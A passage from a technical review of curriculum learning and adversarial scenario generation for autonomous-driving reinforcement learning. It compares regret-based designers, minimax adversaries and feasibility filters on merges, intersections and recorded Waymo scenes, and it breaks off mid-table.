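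This reward is not regret because it does not include what a better driver would have earned. At λ = −1, a nearby car is close to a minimax adversary with a small incentive to drive properly. The nearby car receives the same reward for causing an unavoidable crash as for an avoidable one if the learning car's loss is the same.

The method controls difficulty through λ. Training alternates between the teacher and the learning car. If the learning car succeeds in more than 75% of its drives in an iteration, λ moves one step towards harder traffic. If it succeeds in fewer than 25%, λ moves one step back. Otherwise, λ stays the same. The learning car has a 30% chance of practising at an easier setting, so that it does not forget what it has learned.

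These limits offer some protection against unwinnable scenes. If more than a quarter of the scenes at one setting were unwinnable, the expected success rate would be below 75%, and the learning car would rarely move on to harder traffic. But the unwinnable scenes would stay in its training, because the rule adjusts the setting and does not reject individual scenes. Mei and colleagues instead restrict the generator to solvable scenes.

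Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained in CARLA's ordinary rule-based traffic. They tested both on three new intersections.

| Test traffic | Curriculum: success | Curriculum: collision | Rule-based: success | Rule-based: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rules | 72% | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Teacher, λ = 1 | 65% | 31% | 43% | 38% |
| Teacher, λ = 0 | 45% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
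| Teacher, λ = −1 | 40% | 58% | 41% | 59% |

In rule-based traffic, the curriculum policy had seven times as many collisions as the other policy, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as safer there. It was more assertive, averaging 2.21 metres per second in that traffic compared with 1.35 for the other policy, and it never ran out of time. The other policy ran out of time in 18% of drives because it had learned to wait until every other car had left the intersection.

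The curriculum policy's clearest advantage was in the most cooperative traffic, where many cars stand still to let it through and a driver who waits for everyone else to leave does badly. In the two harder settings, the two policies had almost the same success and collision rates, although the curriculum policy drove about twice as fast. Both crashed in more than half of their drives, and the paper does not report how many of those crashes a better driver could have avoided.

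### Merging without a regret-based designer

No published study appears to have trained a merging policy with PAIRED or prioritized level replay. Researchers have instead designed merging curricula by hand.

*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) starts training with other cars that follow fixed rules and never yield to a merging car. In the second stage, eight learning cars share the road. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) trains a policy in rounds and draws the other cars' behaviour from earlier rounds, so the variety of drivers grows during training. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) starts training on its hardest traffic level with a policy that already drives reasonably well, which reduces risky blind exploration.

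*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) shows why the order of training can matter. The policy has to merge into a slow, crowded lane where some gaps are shorter than 2 metres. When trained in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay on the ramp, which avoids collisions but never completes the merge. The researchers solved this by training first with 5 to 12 cars on the main lane and moving to denser traffic later.

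A replay-based designer might progress from sparse to dense traffic by itself. If the policy never leaves the ramp in dense traffic, it gets the same return every time, so positive value loss and MaxMC are both about zero. In sparse traffic, it sometimes merges and sometimes fails, which produces higher scores. The designer would replay the sparse scenes until the policy began to succeed in denser ones. PAIRED might work less well, since its antagonist could also learn to stay on the ramp.

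### What a merge generator would control

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues reduce a critical merge to three vehicles: the merging car, the car approaching on the main road, and the car ahead of the gap. The outcome depends on their positions and speeds and on how hard they can brake and accelerate. A generator would need at least these parameters:

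- **Gap:** the space between the two cars on the main road. With more cars, the generator would set several gaps or the overall traffic density.
- **Relative speed:** how much faster the main road moves than the merging car.
- **Ramp length:** the distance left for accelerating or stopping, together with what happens at the end. In *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025), a car that reaches the end without an acceptable gap has to change lanes anyway.
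- **Yielding:** whether the approaching driver makes room.

Bouton and colleagues represent yielding with a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver on the main road makes room if the merging car will reach the merge point in less than c times the driver's arrival time. If the driver is 4 seconds away and c is 0.5, the driver makes room only if the merging car is less than 2 seconds away. At c = 0, the driver ignores the merging car until it reaches the merge point.

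The designers would set this parameter very differently. Bouton and colleagues draw c at random for each driver, so the chance that ten drivers all have a level below 0.2 is about one in 10 million, and domain randomization would almost never produce such a scene. A minimax adversary could set every level to zero and pack the cars so tightly that nobody could merge. A designer with access to true regret would usually have no reason to do this.

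### When a merge becomes unwinnable

The parameters interact, so no single value makes a merge impossible. *Trust-MARL* (2025), a study of cooperative merging, limits speed to 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) on the main road and 22.2 m/s (80 km/h) on the ramp, and limits acceleration to 1 m/s².

Suppose a car enters the ramp's final stretch at 22.2 metres per second, accelerates as hard as it can, and changes lanes at the very end. A car on the main road approaches from behind at 33.3 metres per second and gets closer until the two speeds match. If the speed difference at the lane change is Δv, the merging car accelerates at a and the car behind brakes at b, the distance between them shrinks by

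Δv² / (2(a + b))

The gap behind the merging car has to be larger than this.

| Ramp left | Speed at its end | Gap needed if the car behind keeps its speed | Gap needed if it brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 22.2 m/s | 62 m | 21 m |
| 50 m | 24.3 m/s | 40 m | 13 m |
| 150 m | 28.2 m/s | 13 m | 4 m |
| 308 m | 33.3 m/s | 0 m | 0 m |

These minimums leave no safety margin and ignore reaction time. With 50 metres of ramp and a 30-metre gap, the car can merge only if the driver behind brakes. With 150 metres of ramp, the same gap is enough even if that driver does not brake.

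A car that cannot merge may still be able to stop. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from 22.2 metres per second takes 31 metres, so the car can avoid the barrier on any ramp longer than that. Whether the merge counts as unwinnable depends on the definition of success. *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) counts a merge as successful only if the car enters the main road before the acceleration lane ends. By that definition, a car that waits safely on the ramp for the whole episode has failed.

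Waiting can also make the merge harder. The car would need a gap of 554 metres behind it if it started from a standstill with the same acceleration and the traffic did not yield.

A policy's own choices can make a winnable merge unwinnable. In a simulation from *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), a standard controller braked too late. After 63 seconds it could no longer find an action that met its safety constraints, and the run ended in a potential crash at 66 seconds. A controller that looked further ahead slowed down earlier and merged safely. This merge has high regret and is worth training on because a better driver succeeds from the same starting point. If a generator started the scene at the 64th second instead, no driver might be able to avoid the crash.

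Unknown intentions complicate the test further. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner infers whether an approaching driver will yield and delays the merge if the driver does not. This works only if the driver's intention becomes clear in time. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) makes this condition precise by allowing a driving strategy to respond differently to two possible futures only after they diverge and the car's sensors have had time to register the difference. If the driver's intention becomes clear only after the last moment for braking, there may be a safe response to each future but no single strategy that is safe in both.

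Da also excludes collisions caused solely by another driver's malicious behaviour, because the car cannot rule these out on its own. A designer that controls the approaching driver can produce this kind of collision, for example by having the driver accelerate into a gap after the merging car has committed to it.

### An intersection policy on a motorway ramp

Intersections and merges both require a driver to judge gaps and decide who goes first, so practice at intersections might help with merging. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*. In Highway-Env, a simple driving simulator, they trained policies only at intersections and then tried them on a motorway merge without further training.

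The experiment compared three systems. The first is a PPO policy that controls the car by itself. The second uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch of driving along a given path, carries out the first step and plans again. In the third, a PPO policy recommends a speed and MPC controls the car. The table gives success rates over 1,000 drives for each system and difficulty level.

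| System | Intersection: easy | Intersection: moderate | Intersection: hard | Merge: easy | Merge: moderate | Merge: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 83.4% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MPC alone | 89.4% | 77.6% | 62.8% | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| PPO with MPC | 94.8% | 82.6% | 67.3% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |

The PPO policy left the road within the first few steps of every merge, before it had to interact with other vehicles, so its result is weak evidence about whether it had learned to judge gaps. It may have failed at basic steering because its inputs include each vehicle's global coordinates, which may have differed from those in training when the road layout changed.

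The combined system is a better test of judgement, because MPC keeps it on the road. In hard traffic, the learned policy's speed advice raised the success rate at intersections by 4.5 percentage points and lowered it by the same amount on merges. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to adjust its speed for traffic from several directions, and these adjustments disrupted MPC's search for a good moment to merge.

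The hard intersection scenes include, by design, collisions that are difficult or impossible to avoid, so the highest achievable success rate on them is unknown. No system was trained with a regret-based designer, and the researchers did not test whether a policy trained on merges could handle intersections.

A regret-based designer whose parameters described only intersections could never generate a ramp, so it would not close this gap by itself. Li, Sifakis and colleagues treat merging and crossing as separate situations that need separate tests. The generator of Abouelazm and colleagues already starts by picking a road layout, so adding ramps to its options would be a natural way to train one policy on both merging and crossing. The designer would then have to compare regret across the two tasks, and if the reward gave merges a wider range of returns, most of the training could end up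 being on merges.

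## Replaying recorded traffic scenarios at scale

A designer who uses recorded traffic does not need to generate scenes. Each recording includes a real road, real traffic and, for each car, a human-driven trajectory to its final position. Koprulu and colleagues use such recordings in their method, Curriculum Learning for Autonomous Driving (CL4AD). Prioritized level replay selects the scenes, and a single policy drives all the controlled cars in them.

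### Recorded scenes as levels

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and run in a fast simulator that Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues introduced in *GPUDrive* (2024). Each scene lasts 9 seconds. The recording supplies the road map and, for each car, a starting state and a goal, which is the car's last recorded position.

A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its goal and loses 0.75 points for colliding or leaving the road. A crash does not end the drive, so a car can hit something and still reach its goal. The policy controls up to 64 cars in a scene, and each car perceives only what is within 50 metres. The scenes have no pedestrians or cyclists.

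Once a scene starts, the controlled cars follow the policy rather than the recording, so the traffic soon differs from what Waymo's car observed.

### How CL4AD chooses scenes

CL4AD runs 800 scenes in parallel and chooses a new batch after every 2 million steps, counted over all cars. Each time, it has a 50% chance of drawing scenes that the policy has not driven yet. Otherwise, it replays stored scenes according to their score and staleness. A scene's score is an average over its cars and latest runs. PPO trains the policy on every drive, as in the original PLR. Calculating the scores adds about 1% to the running time.

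The buffer is as large as the training set, so CL4AD never discards a scene. It ranks the scenes and uses a temperature β of 2 or 4, much higher than the 0.3 that Jiang and colleagues used in mazes. With 1,000 scenes and β = 0.3, the score term would give the top-ranked scene 10 billion times the weight of the lowest-ranked one. The ratio is about 32 at β = 2 and 6 at β = 4. Koprulu and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally worked better as the training set grew, because low temperatures concentrate training on a few scenes.

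Such mild selection does little to filter out unwinnable scenes. Even without the effect of staleness, the last-ranked of 1,000 scenes has about half the average weight at β = 2 and three quarters of it at β = 4.

### Seven ways to score a scene

Koprulu and colleagues compared three estimates of regret, two scores based on success, and two based on how closely the cars follow the recorded drivers.

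| Group | Score | A scene scores highly when |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Absolute value loss | Drives go much better or much worse than predicted |
| Regret | Positive value loss | Drives go better than predicted |
| Regret | MaxMC | The cars' best past returns are well above the predictions |
| Success | Learnability | About half the cars reach their goals |
| Success | Strict learnability | About half the cars reach their goals without a collision or leaving the road |
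| Realism | Position error | Cars are far from where the recorded drivers were at that moment |
| Realism | Action error | Cars steer and accelerate differently from the recorded drivers |

The last three scores are new. Learnability also differs slightly, because CL4AD measures the success rate as the share of cars in a scene that reach their goals, whereas Rutherford and colleagues calculated it from repeated attempts.

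This introduces a new source of error in the score. Suppose a scene has two cars, one that always reaches its goal and one whose goal is unreachable. The success rate is always 50%, so the scene gets the maximum learnability of 0.25, although neither car can improve. Scoring each car separately over repeated attempts would give both a learnability of zero.

### Faster training at three scales

The experiments used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, and mainly compared how much training was needed to reach a 99% success rate on unseen scenes.

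| Training scenes | Unseen test scenes | Improvement over uniform sampling | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | A billion fewer steps and 77% less wall-clock time | Best PLR variant |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | Over 55% fewer steps | MaxMC or action error |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 72% better sample efficiency | Learnability |

If every step takes about the same time, the first row implies that uniform sampling needed roughly 1.3 billion steps and the curriculum 0.3 billion. On a smaller graphics processor that could run only 100 scenes at once, the curriculum reached 99% success 67% faster than uniform sampling.

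Koprulu and colleagues also tested four fixed preferences, for scenes with dense, sparse, fast or widely spaced traffic. On 1,000 scenes, the curriculum reached the same success rate 40% faster than the preference for sparse traffic and 66% faster than the one for dense traffic. On 80,000 scenes, however, the preference for dense traffic did as well as the curriculum, even though it only counted the cars in each scene while the curriculum used a score that the algorithm kept updating. This last result comes from only two training runs per method, compared with three for the smaller sets.

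The 99% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because Waymo withholds most of each recording in its public test set, so the goals in the test scenes are only about one second of driving away. A car that reaches its goal also counts as successful even if it crashes on the way. Koprulu and colleagues measured collision and off-road rates separately, and both were close to zero by the end of training on 1,000 scenes, but short drives leave little time to crash or leave the road.

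Uniform sampling can reach a similar level on longer drives. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a policy this way in GPUDrive for a billion steps and tested it on 10,000 unseen scenes. Cars reached 99.8% of their goals, or 99.4% excluding parked cars and others that barely had to move. The curriculum therefore mainly saves computation.

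Randomly chosen Waymo scenes are also fairly easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) compared 1,000 random scenes with 1,000 selected for features such as crossing paths, near misses and nearby traffic. A simple rule-based driver that follows its lane and keeps its distance scored 55 out of 100 on the random scenes and 15 on the selected ones. Koprulu and colleagues did not test CL4AD on a selection like this, so it is unclear how much their curriculum helps with difficult interactions.

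A policy's score also depends on the traffic around it. On the selected scenes, a policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained by self-play scored 59 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, but 37 among cars that replayed human drives. Part of this drop is because replayed cars do not react, which also lowered the rule-based drivers' scores. But the self-play policy also did worse with most other reactive traffic, and the researchers conclude that such policies overfit to the drivers they trained with.

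### Which scenes the scores favoured

The regret estimates increasingly favoured scenes with more cars than average, while the success scores shifted towards scenes with few cars because of how CL4AD measures success. If one of two cars fails, the success rate is 50% and learnability is 0.25. If one of twenty fails, the success rate is 95% and learnability is about 0.05. A crowded scene can therefore appear almost mastered even though one of its cars keeps failing.

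Absolute value loss was the weakest scoring method on 1,000 scenes, only slightly better than uniform sampling. The score rose with collision and off-road rates because cars keep driving after a crash and can incur several penalties. Each unexpected penalty makes the value network's prediction wrong, which raises the scene's score and makes it more likely to be replayed.

Positive value loss does not count drives that go worse than predicted, so crashes do not raise it in the same way. But it did not clearly correlate with success, collisions or leaving the road. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to noisy value predictions early in training, as Rutherford and colleagues did in robot navigation. The three regret estimates agreed more closely with a larger training set, probably because more varied driving improved the value network.

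MaxMC was the most reliable of the three because it uses returns that the cars actually achieved. In JaxNav, by contrast, MaxMC often selected levels that the robot had already mastered. MaxMC's ranking was also relatively stable. Over a full training run on 1,000 scenes, only 34 different scenes entered its top ten, compared with 48 to 70 for the success scores and the other regret estimates. One likely reason is that a car's best past return never goes down.

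Learnability was highest where success was low and crashes were common. The score peaks at 50% success, and this pattern arose because the analysis included many policies from late in training, when most scenes had success rates near 100% and those with remaining failures were closer to 50%.

The realism scores did not correlate with performance or with each other, yet training with them was still faster than with uniform sampling. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that a policy early in training deviates most from the human drive in difficult scenes, so the error initially measures difficulty. Once the policy reaches its goals reliably, the error mostly reflects differences in driving style.

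Scores from different groups can also be combined. Strict learnability alone was the slowest PLR variant on 1,000 scenes. When CL4AD averaged the strict learnability and MaxMC rankings, the policy did at least as well early in training as with either score alone. The combination may have provided a better mix of dense and sparse traffic, but CL4AD did not test this explanation.

### Why scenes stay difficult in self-play

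In self-play, every policy update changes how all the cars in the scene behave, whereas a bend on an empty race track stays the same as the driver improves. Suppose two cars approaching a narrow gap have both learned to wait. If an update makes one more assertive, it gets through sooner, but the other must now recognise that the first will not wait. A scene that had become routine can then produce crashes again.

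Koprulu and colleagues describe this as a persistent learning frontier. Crowded scenes have more such interactions, and large-scale training makes the changes more abrupt because each policy update uses more than 500,000 steps from hundreds of scenes. A stored score can go out of date quickly, so they use a high temperature to spread training over many scenes when the exact ranking is unreliable.

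Self-play also weakens the link between MaxMC and regret. A car may have reached its goal once because another car happened to stop and leave the road clear. If the other car now always drives on, the old return may no longer be achievable, but MaxMC still uses it as the benchmark.

With a smaller buffer that held only 100 of the 1,000 scenes, the policy reached high success rates early but collided and left the road more often during the first 600 updates. Koprulu and colleagues explain that the remaining safety failures were spread over many scenes, and the small buffer gave the policy less practice on them.

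### Faster learning, but not more human driving

Koprulu and colleagues also measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark that compares simulated driving with recorded driving. They tested the policy once controlling all cars and once controlling a single car among replayed human drives. The table shows results for policies trained on 1,000 scenes, with higher values meaning closer agreement with the recordings.

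| | Recorded drives | Uniform sampling | PLR, range over seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism, all cars | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Overall realism, single car | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Off-road behaviour, all cars | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Off-road behaviour, single car | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.42–0.65 |

Every PLR variant drove less realistically than the policy trained on uniformly sampled scenes, with the largest gap in off-road behaviour. Recorded drivers almost never leave the road, so the lower realism values there probably mean that the PLR policies left it more often, which the short test drives would tend to hide. However, the PLR policies stayed slightly closer to the recorded positions on average, which Koprulu and colleagues link to reaching goals more efficiently.

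Choosing scenes by position or action error did not help. These scores change which scenes the policy practises, but PPO still reinforces whatever driving gets a high reward. If a car can reach its goal by cutting across the road in an unusual way, more practice on that scene may just make the policy better at that manoeuvre.

Changing the training objective can make a policy drive more like a human. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a small policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then penalised the self-play policy for actions to which the imitator assigned low probability. Among replayed human traffic, the self-play policy's at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. The policy also matched recorded driving more closely.

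### No new scenes, and no test of robust PLR

CL4AD can only replay recorded scenes. Koprulu and colleagues suggest using ACCEL to change the cars' positions, speeds or goals, but the edits would have to keep the scene drivable and consistent with the road. PAIRED would need a generator that can output a whole scene instead of the number of a recorded one.

Koprulu and colleagues did not test robust PLR, which trains the policy only on replayed levels. It would probably make little difference with 1,000 scenes. CL4AD uses 800 scenes per batch, so it runs out of new ones after two or three of the roughly 1,000 batches in a full run, and only replays scenes after that. With 80,000 scenes, new ones fill about 100 batches, so robust PLR would change roughly a tenth of the training.

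### Can a recorded scene be unwinnable?

Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assumed that every car could reach its goal because a human had driven there within 9 seconds. This is a good reason to expect few unwinnable scenes, but the simulator does not reproduce everything that made the human drive possible.

One problem is faulty maps. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) checked whether the recorded paths in *Nocturne*, an earlier simulator based on Waymo recordings, crossed any road edge marked as impassable. Even after they shrank the cars slightly to allow for small position errors, about 3% of vehicles crossed such an edge, for example because the map lacked a small gap in it. Another 2% overlapped with something at the start, mostly in car parks.

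Kazemkhani and colleagues found that about 2% of goals in GPUDrive were unreachable because of labelling errors, such as a car park exit labelled as a solid edge. GPUDrive makes these cars replay their recorded drives, which removes the known cases from training. After analysing the remaining failures, the researchers still estimated that no policy could reach more than about 98% of the goals.

Cornelisse and colleagues' later policy exceeded that limit, possibly because cars in their set-up can drive through a road edge and only lose points. If a car crosses once through an exit wrongly labelled as a road edge and reaches its goal, it earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points before discounting. A car that respects the edge earns zero, so a designer would assign it a regret of 0.25 even though no car can reach that goal without a violation. Strict learnability avoids this error if every car in the scene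 has the same problem.

The simulated car may also be unable to do what the human driver did. In the 2025 set-up of Cornelisse and colleagues, which CL4AD largely follows, cars brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and see 50 metres ahead. A car travelling faster than 72 km/h therefore cannot stop in time for a stationary car that has just come into view and has to steer around it, which may be impossible in dense traffic. Vinitsky and colleagues similarly say that limited vision and only one second of prior context may make some scenes in Nocturne unsolvable.

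Cars that replay their recorded drives can cause a different problem because they don't react to the learning car. The learning car can in principle succeed by repeating the human's drive, but if it brakes half a second earlier, the replayed car behind may hit it. In the 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data collided in 2.0% of the tests with replayed traffic, but was at fault in only 0.7% of them. Some of the other collisions may still have been avoidable, since a driver can often prevent a crash that someone else would have caused.

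Recording errors add impossible events to replayed scenes. A Waymo car records only the traffic it can see, so other vehicles may appear halfway through a scene. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that 20% of 56 inspected policy failures on Waymo scenes involved a vehicle appearing in front of or inside the policy's car. Even the recorded human drives registered collisions in 0.61% of cases. Vinitsky and colleagues reduce this problem by including only vehicles present from the start.

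In self-play, it is usually possible for every car to reach its goal, because they could all repeat their recorded drives. But one car may have no way to reach its goal if, for example, another stops across the only exit. The scene can become solvable again once the policy learns to keep the exit clear. CL4AD's weak filter may be useful here, because a method that permanently discarded the scene could not train on it later.

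Traffic lights complicate such coordination. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) reports that about 68% of the scenes in the dataset involve intersections with traffic lights, and some recordings do not include the state of the light. Cornelisse and colleagues left traffic lights out of their 2025 experiments, so cars that waited at a red light in the recording could enter the intersection at the same time as crossing traffic.

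In those experiments, at least one car failed to reach its goal, collided or left the road in 896 of the 10,000 test scenes. The worst failures often occurred at roundabouts, in tight corners, in crowded traffic or where a distant goal left little time. These conditions are hard, but the scenes may still have been solvable.

Another experiment in the same study shows why failure is weak evidence that a scene is unsolvable. When the researchers placed the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the policy reached only 53.5% of the goals. After 15 more minutes of training on those scenes, it reached all of them. Further training could also help identify unsolvable recordings, because a scene that a policy still fails after training specifically on it would deserve a closer look. Koprulu and colleagues do not report such a check or how often each score selected unsolvable scenes, so the faster training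 does not show that their regret estimates avoided them.

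## Whether regret-based designers avoid unwinnable scenarios better than minimax adversaries

The most direct comparisons between regret-based designers and minimax adversaries come from mazes. A maze is unwinnable if blocks cut the agent off from the goal, which a simple path search can detect. Traffic has no such simple test, so driving researchers mostly rely on reference drivers to identify unwinnable scenes.

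### Mazes with unreachable goals

Dennis and colleagues let a generator place the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13-by-13 grid. Two blocks can wall off a goal in a corner, so the generator can easily make a maze impossible. For the minimax version, they removed PAIRED's antagonist and rewarded the same kind of generator for lowering the protagonist's return. The table gives success rates on two of the hardest test mazes, over ten attempts by each of five policies.

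| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues do not report how many mazes were impossible. They plot the average shortest path to the goal and count impossible mazes as zero, so a low average could mean many impossible mazes or many easy ones. PAIRED's average kept rising, so impossible mazes were at least not coming to dominate.

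A minimax adversary also came last when Jiang and colleagues tested policies on eight mazes, having let the generators place 25 blocks. Its policies solved about 0% of the mazes, compared with 20% for PAIRED, 40% for domain randomization and 60% for robust PLR. Both regret-based designers, PAIRED and robust PLR, therefore beat the minimax adversary, but PAIRED's policies solved only half as many mazes as those trained on random mazes.

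PAIRED probably beat domain randomization in the first study because it could place more blocks. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random mazes in that study were limited to 25 blocks. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. This does not affect the comparison between PAIRED and minimax, because both generators could place 50 blocks.

Mazes are also an easier test for regret than traffic. Every failure in a maze scores zero, so an impossible maze cannot gain regret the way an unwinnable traffic scenario can when some crashes score worse than others.

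Even in mazes, regret gives a generator no guidance if almost everything it builds is impossible. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that filled in the grid square by square. The mazes its agents solved had an average shortest path of about 2 squares, compared with about 15 for the standard generator. The researchers suspect that the untrained generator built too many impossible mazes. Both agents fail on such mazes, so the estimated regret is zero and doesn't indicate which changes would help. The researchers recommend making sure that even an untrained generator produces some feasible levels.

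### Penalising impossible levels

PAIRED's results may reflect poor regret estimates or unstable training rather than a flaw in the objective. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) reduce both problems in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. They train a separate reference policy on each level the designer considers, which gives a better estimate of the best possible return. Their algorithm also adds new levels and policies in rounds and recalculates the best mix for each side, which brings training close to a Nash equilibrium.

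In Lanier and colleagues' Lava World, the designer hides a goal on a small platform or in the lava around it. The agent loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, for up to 20 steps. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and subtracts 15 points, even if the goal is there. The researchers call a level feasible if some policy can score at least −10, so every level with its goal in the lava is infeasible.

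The minimax adversary learned to put every goal in the lava. Its agent learned to jump in at once, because jumping in loses 15 points and a fruitless search loses 20. Randomly placed goals led to the same behaviour, since most of them were in the lava.

The regret designer put most goals on the platform but some in the lava, so its agent's worst result on the feasible levels was worse than it could have been. A lava goal is unwinnable but still has some regret, because an agent that searches for all 20 steps could have saved about 5 points by jumping. The stalled lorry in the four-merge example has regret for the same reason. Some regret on the platform goals is also irreducible, because the agent cannot see where the goal is, and this probably allows lava goals to have similar regret.

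The method that Lanier and colleagues propose, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), keeps the minimax objective but penalises the designer for infeasible levels. The designer tries to minimise

U(π, θ) = V^θ(π) if the best possible return on θ is at least λ, and C otherwise

where λ is the feasibility threshold and C is a large positive number. In Lava World, FARR's agent had the best worst-case result on the feasible levels.

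Experiments with three simulated robots gave similar results. Each robot had to move forward while the designer pushed it with varying horizontal forces. The minimax adversary chose forces that the robots could not handle, and training failed. Regret and domain randomization worked well for some feasibility thresholds and poorly for others, while FARR worked well for all.

Checking feasibility this way takes a lot of compute. Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies on each of 121 force settings, or 847 policies per robot, to find out which settings were feasible for the final test. A traffic simulator with dozens of free parameters has far too many settings to check this way.

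### A regret-like reward in traffic

An experiment with simulated motorway traffic comes close to comparing the two objectives in driving. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train a teacher that takes over some of the cars in a recorded scene and tries to make a student's cars crash. The teacher must also show that it can get every car through the scene safely. Its reward is

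student's collisions − teacher's own collisions + β × realism

where realism is higher when the cars stay close to recorded human driving, and β sets its weight. If the student and the teacher each have one collision, the first two terms cancel, much as the returns of two failing drivers do in PAIRED. Without the teacher's own collisions, the reward describes a minimax adversary that has an incentive to behave realistically.

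Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting students on recorded motorway scenes and on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous ones, including aggressive cut-ins and hard braking.

| Teacher's reward | Collisions in recorded scenes | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Student's collisions only | 2.48% | 16.37% |
| Student's minus teacher's collisions | 2.33% | 18.62% |
| Student's collisions plus realism | 1.75% | 2.14% |
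| All three terms | 0.00% | 8.78% |

The last two rows are the closest to a comparison of minimax and regret. Subtracting the teacher's collisions eliminated the student's collisions in recorded traffic but quadrupled them in dangerous scenes. Zhang and colleagues explain that without this subtraction, the teacher created extremely difficult scenes, so the student became overcautious and made unnecessary, extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic.

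The experiment supports the regret-like reward for everyday driving, but not for emergencies. It measures how the students drove but doesn't measure how many of the teacher's scenes were unwinnable. The table gives one figure per version and doesn't show how much results varied between training runs.

Subtracting the teacher's collisions works only if the teacher and student face the same scene. A teacher that controls every car can make its attacking cars gentler during its own demonstration, so an unwinnable scene appears solvable. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues train separate networks for attacking and demonstrating, and they copy the attacking cars' actions from one drive to the other. Without either measure, the student's collision rate rose to 0.29% in recorded scenes and fell to 1.3% in dangerous ones. Leaving out the teacher's collisions altogether had a similar result.

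### Checking scenes with a reference driver

Other driving researchers keep a generator that searches for collisions and add a separate test of whether the car could have avoided them. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) start with a recorded scene and adjust the other vehicles' movements until one hits the car under test. Their method, STRIVE, makes these adjustments within a learned model of traffic and penalises unlikely behaviour, but it penalises the vehicle about to cause the crash least because the model's training data contained no collisions.

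STRIVE then runs a second optimisation to search for a path that would have avoided the crash, and filters out the scene if it finds none. An earlier method instead required attacking vehicles to keep clear of the car's recorded path. That rule leaves the car a known escape, but it excludes scenes where the recorded path is blocked and another escape exists. Rempe and colleagues used the STRIVE scenes to tune a rule-based planner, so their study does not show how the filter affects reinforcement learning.

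Mei and colleagues use such a test to change the generator itself. Their framework, AlignADV, works with 480 recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset. The generator is tuned in four steps:

1. A traffic-prediction model proposes 32 future paths for a vehicle that interacts with the learning car.
2. A rule-based expert drives the learning car through the scene once for each path.
3. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
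4. Training raises the probability of solvable paths and lowers that of unsolvable ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of examples. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, it minimises

−log σ(β log[G(w)/G₀(w)] − β log[G(l)/G₀(l)])

G is the probability the tuned generator assigns to a path, G₀ is the probability the original generator assigns to it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as w becomes more probable relative to l. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, AlignADV ranks a path higher the further the expert gets before failing.

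Tuning reduced the number of unsolved paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenes remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds before and after tuning.

Even before tuning, then, the expert could solve 96% of the paths from a generator meant to cause collisions. This is probably because the paths came from a model of real traffic, which rarely produces the kind of attack that an unrestricted adversary could.

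However, this figure may understate the problem during training. The percentages are consistent with 15,360 tested paths, or 32 for each of the 480 scenes, so they probably cover every proposed path. Training uses the path most likely to cause a collision, and such paths may be unsolvable more often. The original 606 failures could include one from every scene, whereas the remaining 20 can affect at most 20 scenes, or about 4%.

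### Training on solvable attacks

Mei and colleagues compared AlignADV with CAT, a 2023 method that also trains the policy on likely collisions but doesn't test whether scenes are solvable. The table gives crash rates in normal and adversarial traffic, with the reported spread. The methods in the last four rows all use AlignADV's tuned generator and differ only in how they choose scenes.

| Training scenes and sampling rule | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
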